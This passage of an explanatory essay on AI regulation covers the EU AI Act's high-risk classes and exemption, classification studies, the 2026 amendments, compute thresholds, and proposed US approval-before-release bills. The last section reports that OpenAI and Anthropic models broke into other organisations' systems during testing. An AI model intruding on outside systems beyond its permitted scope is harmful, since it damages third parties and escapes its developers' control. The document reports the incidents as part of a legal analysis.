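| Does it profile people? | No, it only organises information | Yes, it evaluates their suitability |
| Does it meet a condition? | Yes, it prepares material for recruiters | No, it makes an assessment itself |
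| Result | Exempt | High-risk |

In the European Commission's view, the ranking tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The Commission also holds that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting one system into parts that look harmless. If the database fed its output into the ranking tool, the Commission would assess the two together.

The line between these two tools is clear, but other cases are closer. Another tool the draft classes as high-risk searches job sites and a recruitment agency's own files for people who match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and then produces a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years of experience may get nearly the same list. The draft calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, though this doesn't change the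 result.

The exemption also depends on what a system does, with no separate assessment of how much harm it could cause. The draft accepts that some risks may remain in an exempt system. If the database fails to read the degree on 3% of foreign CVs, recruiters who search by degree will never see those applicants, but the tool could still be exempt. Leaving out a separate assessment of harm makes the rule easier to apply, but it also means that the class stops following the risk.

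A provider that uses the exemption decides for itself that its system qualifies. It has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can later overrule it and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The savings may be large. A 2021 estimate prepared for the Commission, which appliedAI Institute for Europe cites, put the first-year cost of compliance for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. Some providers will probably leave out a ranking feature to avoid that cost, much as food producers in Chile kept products just under the sugar limit. That protects applicants from bad rankings, but it may also deprive them of a tool that ranks more fairly than some recruiters do.

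### How often is the class unclear?

The appliedAI study *AI Act* (2023) classed 18% of 106 AI systems used in companies as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It could not clearly classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been between 18% and 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure or law enforcement.

These figures are weak evidence of how clear the law is now, because the researchers worked from three competing drafts of the Act. The *Risk Classification Database* from the appliedAI Institute for Europe notes that the researchers did not consider the exemption in Article 6(3), that most of the systems were industrial, and that some were unclear only because the researchers had too little information about them.

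The institute's newer study applied the final Act to 2,451 AI uses from 628 German startups. A language model classified each use from public descriptions, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers could not classify 69 startups, or 11%. One of these sells battery-analysis software, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function but not if it only helps batteries last longer. The first study counted systems rather than companies, so the fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the law has become clearer.

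Of the 559 startups that the researchers could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The researchers conclude that the Commission's 2021 estimate, that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk, does not apply to German startups. This does not follow, because each startup had 3.9 uses on average and the study counted only the riskiest. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 1 − 0.93^3.9 = 25% of startups would have at least one high-risk use. The uses within a company are probably similar, so the true share per use may be higher than 7%. But the study ignored Article 6(3), which would lower the share.

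The people who have to classify a system are often engineers or managers with no legal training. In *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large company used an online questionnaire that led them through the Act's rules. They had trouble with legal definitions and the Act's scope, and clear explanations and examples helped. Schnitzer and colleagues also point out that European medical device law uses fixed classes too, but with less uncertainty after decades of practice. Some of the confusion about AI may therefore fade as authorities and courts decide cases.

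Official examples in the Commission's guidelines should help too. The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines by February 2, 2026, but it did not release a draft until May 19. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

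### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Its largest effect was to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses will now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

One reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards meant to show them how to comply. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The delay is understandable, but until December 2027 a tool that ranks applicants can be legally classed as "high-risk" without being subject to any of the duties intended to make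 it safer.

The amendments also made classification under the product route follow the risk more closely. An AI component that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the class, but software that could open the doors between floors would be included.

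Two new bans have applied since December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026). Other changes include a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

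### General-purpose models above 10^25 operations

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. All providers of these models have some duties, such as documenting them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

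The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the number of operations is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it takes 1.08 × 10^25 and is above it, although the two models would probably have very similar abilities.

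A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Outsiders can roughly check the estimate from the number of chips and the length of the training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 29 days to reach the threshold. The threshold also exempts small developers, since few can afford such a run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that the amount of calculation used in training is a good first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, but should not alone determine what safeguards a developer needs.

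Hooker (2024) is more critical, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train could be matched two years later with 5 × 10^24, half the threshold.

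A model can also become more capable after its main training run, when developers give it tools or let it work longer on each problem. The number of training operations is the same whether a company offers the model only to vetted hospitals or publishes its weights for anyone to download.

These are strong objections to using compute as a measure of risk, but weaker objections to using it as a first filter. Missing a dangerous small model does serious harm only if nobody looks at models below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate such models is therefore essential, as is testing what models can do, which the largest companies do with their own capability thresholds.

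### Scenarios or fixed classes?

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the EU's AI Act sorts systems by broad areas of use without a clear method for assessing risk in real situations. They propose assessing specific scenarios with a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The framework considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how well people can respond. They would then weigh the remaining risk against the values that a restriction would affect.

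For the tool that ranks applicants, the hazard might be low scores for people with gaps in their careers. Exposure is small at the bakery and huge on the national platform. Applicants are more vulnerable if most local employers use the same tool, because one bad score could shut them out of most local jobs. A good response might be a quick appeal to a person who reads the whole CV. The case for this method is that all these facts affect the harm, and a class based on the words "recruitment" and "evaluate" leaves them out.

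Defenders of fixed classes can reply that a company needs to know its duties before it spends money on a product. With a list, competitors with the same product are also classified the same way in all 27 member states. If classification depended on scenarios, a provider could more easily get the result it wants by picking a mild scenario or an optimistic estimate of exposure. A regulator would have to redo the analysis to find the error, but it can usually see from a demonstration whether a tool ranks people.

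Assessing each system's scenario could cost more or less than imposing the same duties on a whole category. Suppose an assessment costs €20,000 and exempts a harmless system from duties costing €200,000. Companies as a group save money if the assessments clear more than one system in ten. This calculation leaves out the harm from dangerous systems that pass because of a poor assessment. If nearly every system in a category is dangerous, the assessments are mostly wasted.

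Fixed lists and scenarios can work together. Novelli and colleagues suggest using scenarios to judge whether a risk is significant, to apply the existing Act, and to manage risks inside companies. The most practical arrangement is probably to use a fixed list to decide who has to assess their risks, and scenarios to decide which safeguards they need. The bakery and the job platform would then both be high-risk, but the platform would need far more safeguards.

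### Approval before release in the United States

Members of the US Congress have proposed a different kind of risk class. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced models, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

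| Proposal | Main approach |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some unintended actions by models |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden them.

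The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, based developers' duties on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is easy to check and currently a fair guide to who has the strongest models. But like compute, it would become less reliable if small companies learned to build dangerous models cheaply.

The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat that mistake with AI. He also supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

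Approval before release makes the most sense where a mistake is hard to undo, especially for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. But a regulator has to decide yes or no before most uses exist, and the public may take "approved" to mean "safe". Drug regulators partly avoid these problems by approving a medicine for particular conditions and patients. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model for use by vetted security professionals first, or require a new review before a developer gives the model powerful tools.

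### When a test harms outsiders

A review before release can also come too late. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, models broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

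The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Their best argument is probably that the companies meant to run sealed tests, and that a faulty configuration does not turn a simulation into a real-world trial. The exemption would also lose much of its value if researchers lost its protection whenever something went wrong.

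But the models broke into real servers, whatever the testers intended. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. And the exemption is harder to invoke for a model that customers could already use during the test.

The second reading seems to fit the purpose of the Act better, but the wording also allows the first, and the Court of Justice may have to decide. Other laws, such as those on computer crime and compensation, still apply during testing. But if the companies' reading is right, the AI Act would cover a model that broke into a hospital's network only if it did so after its release.
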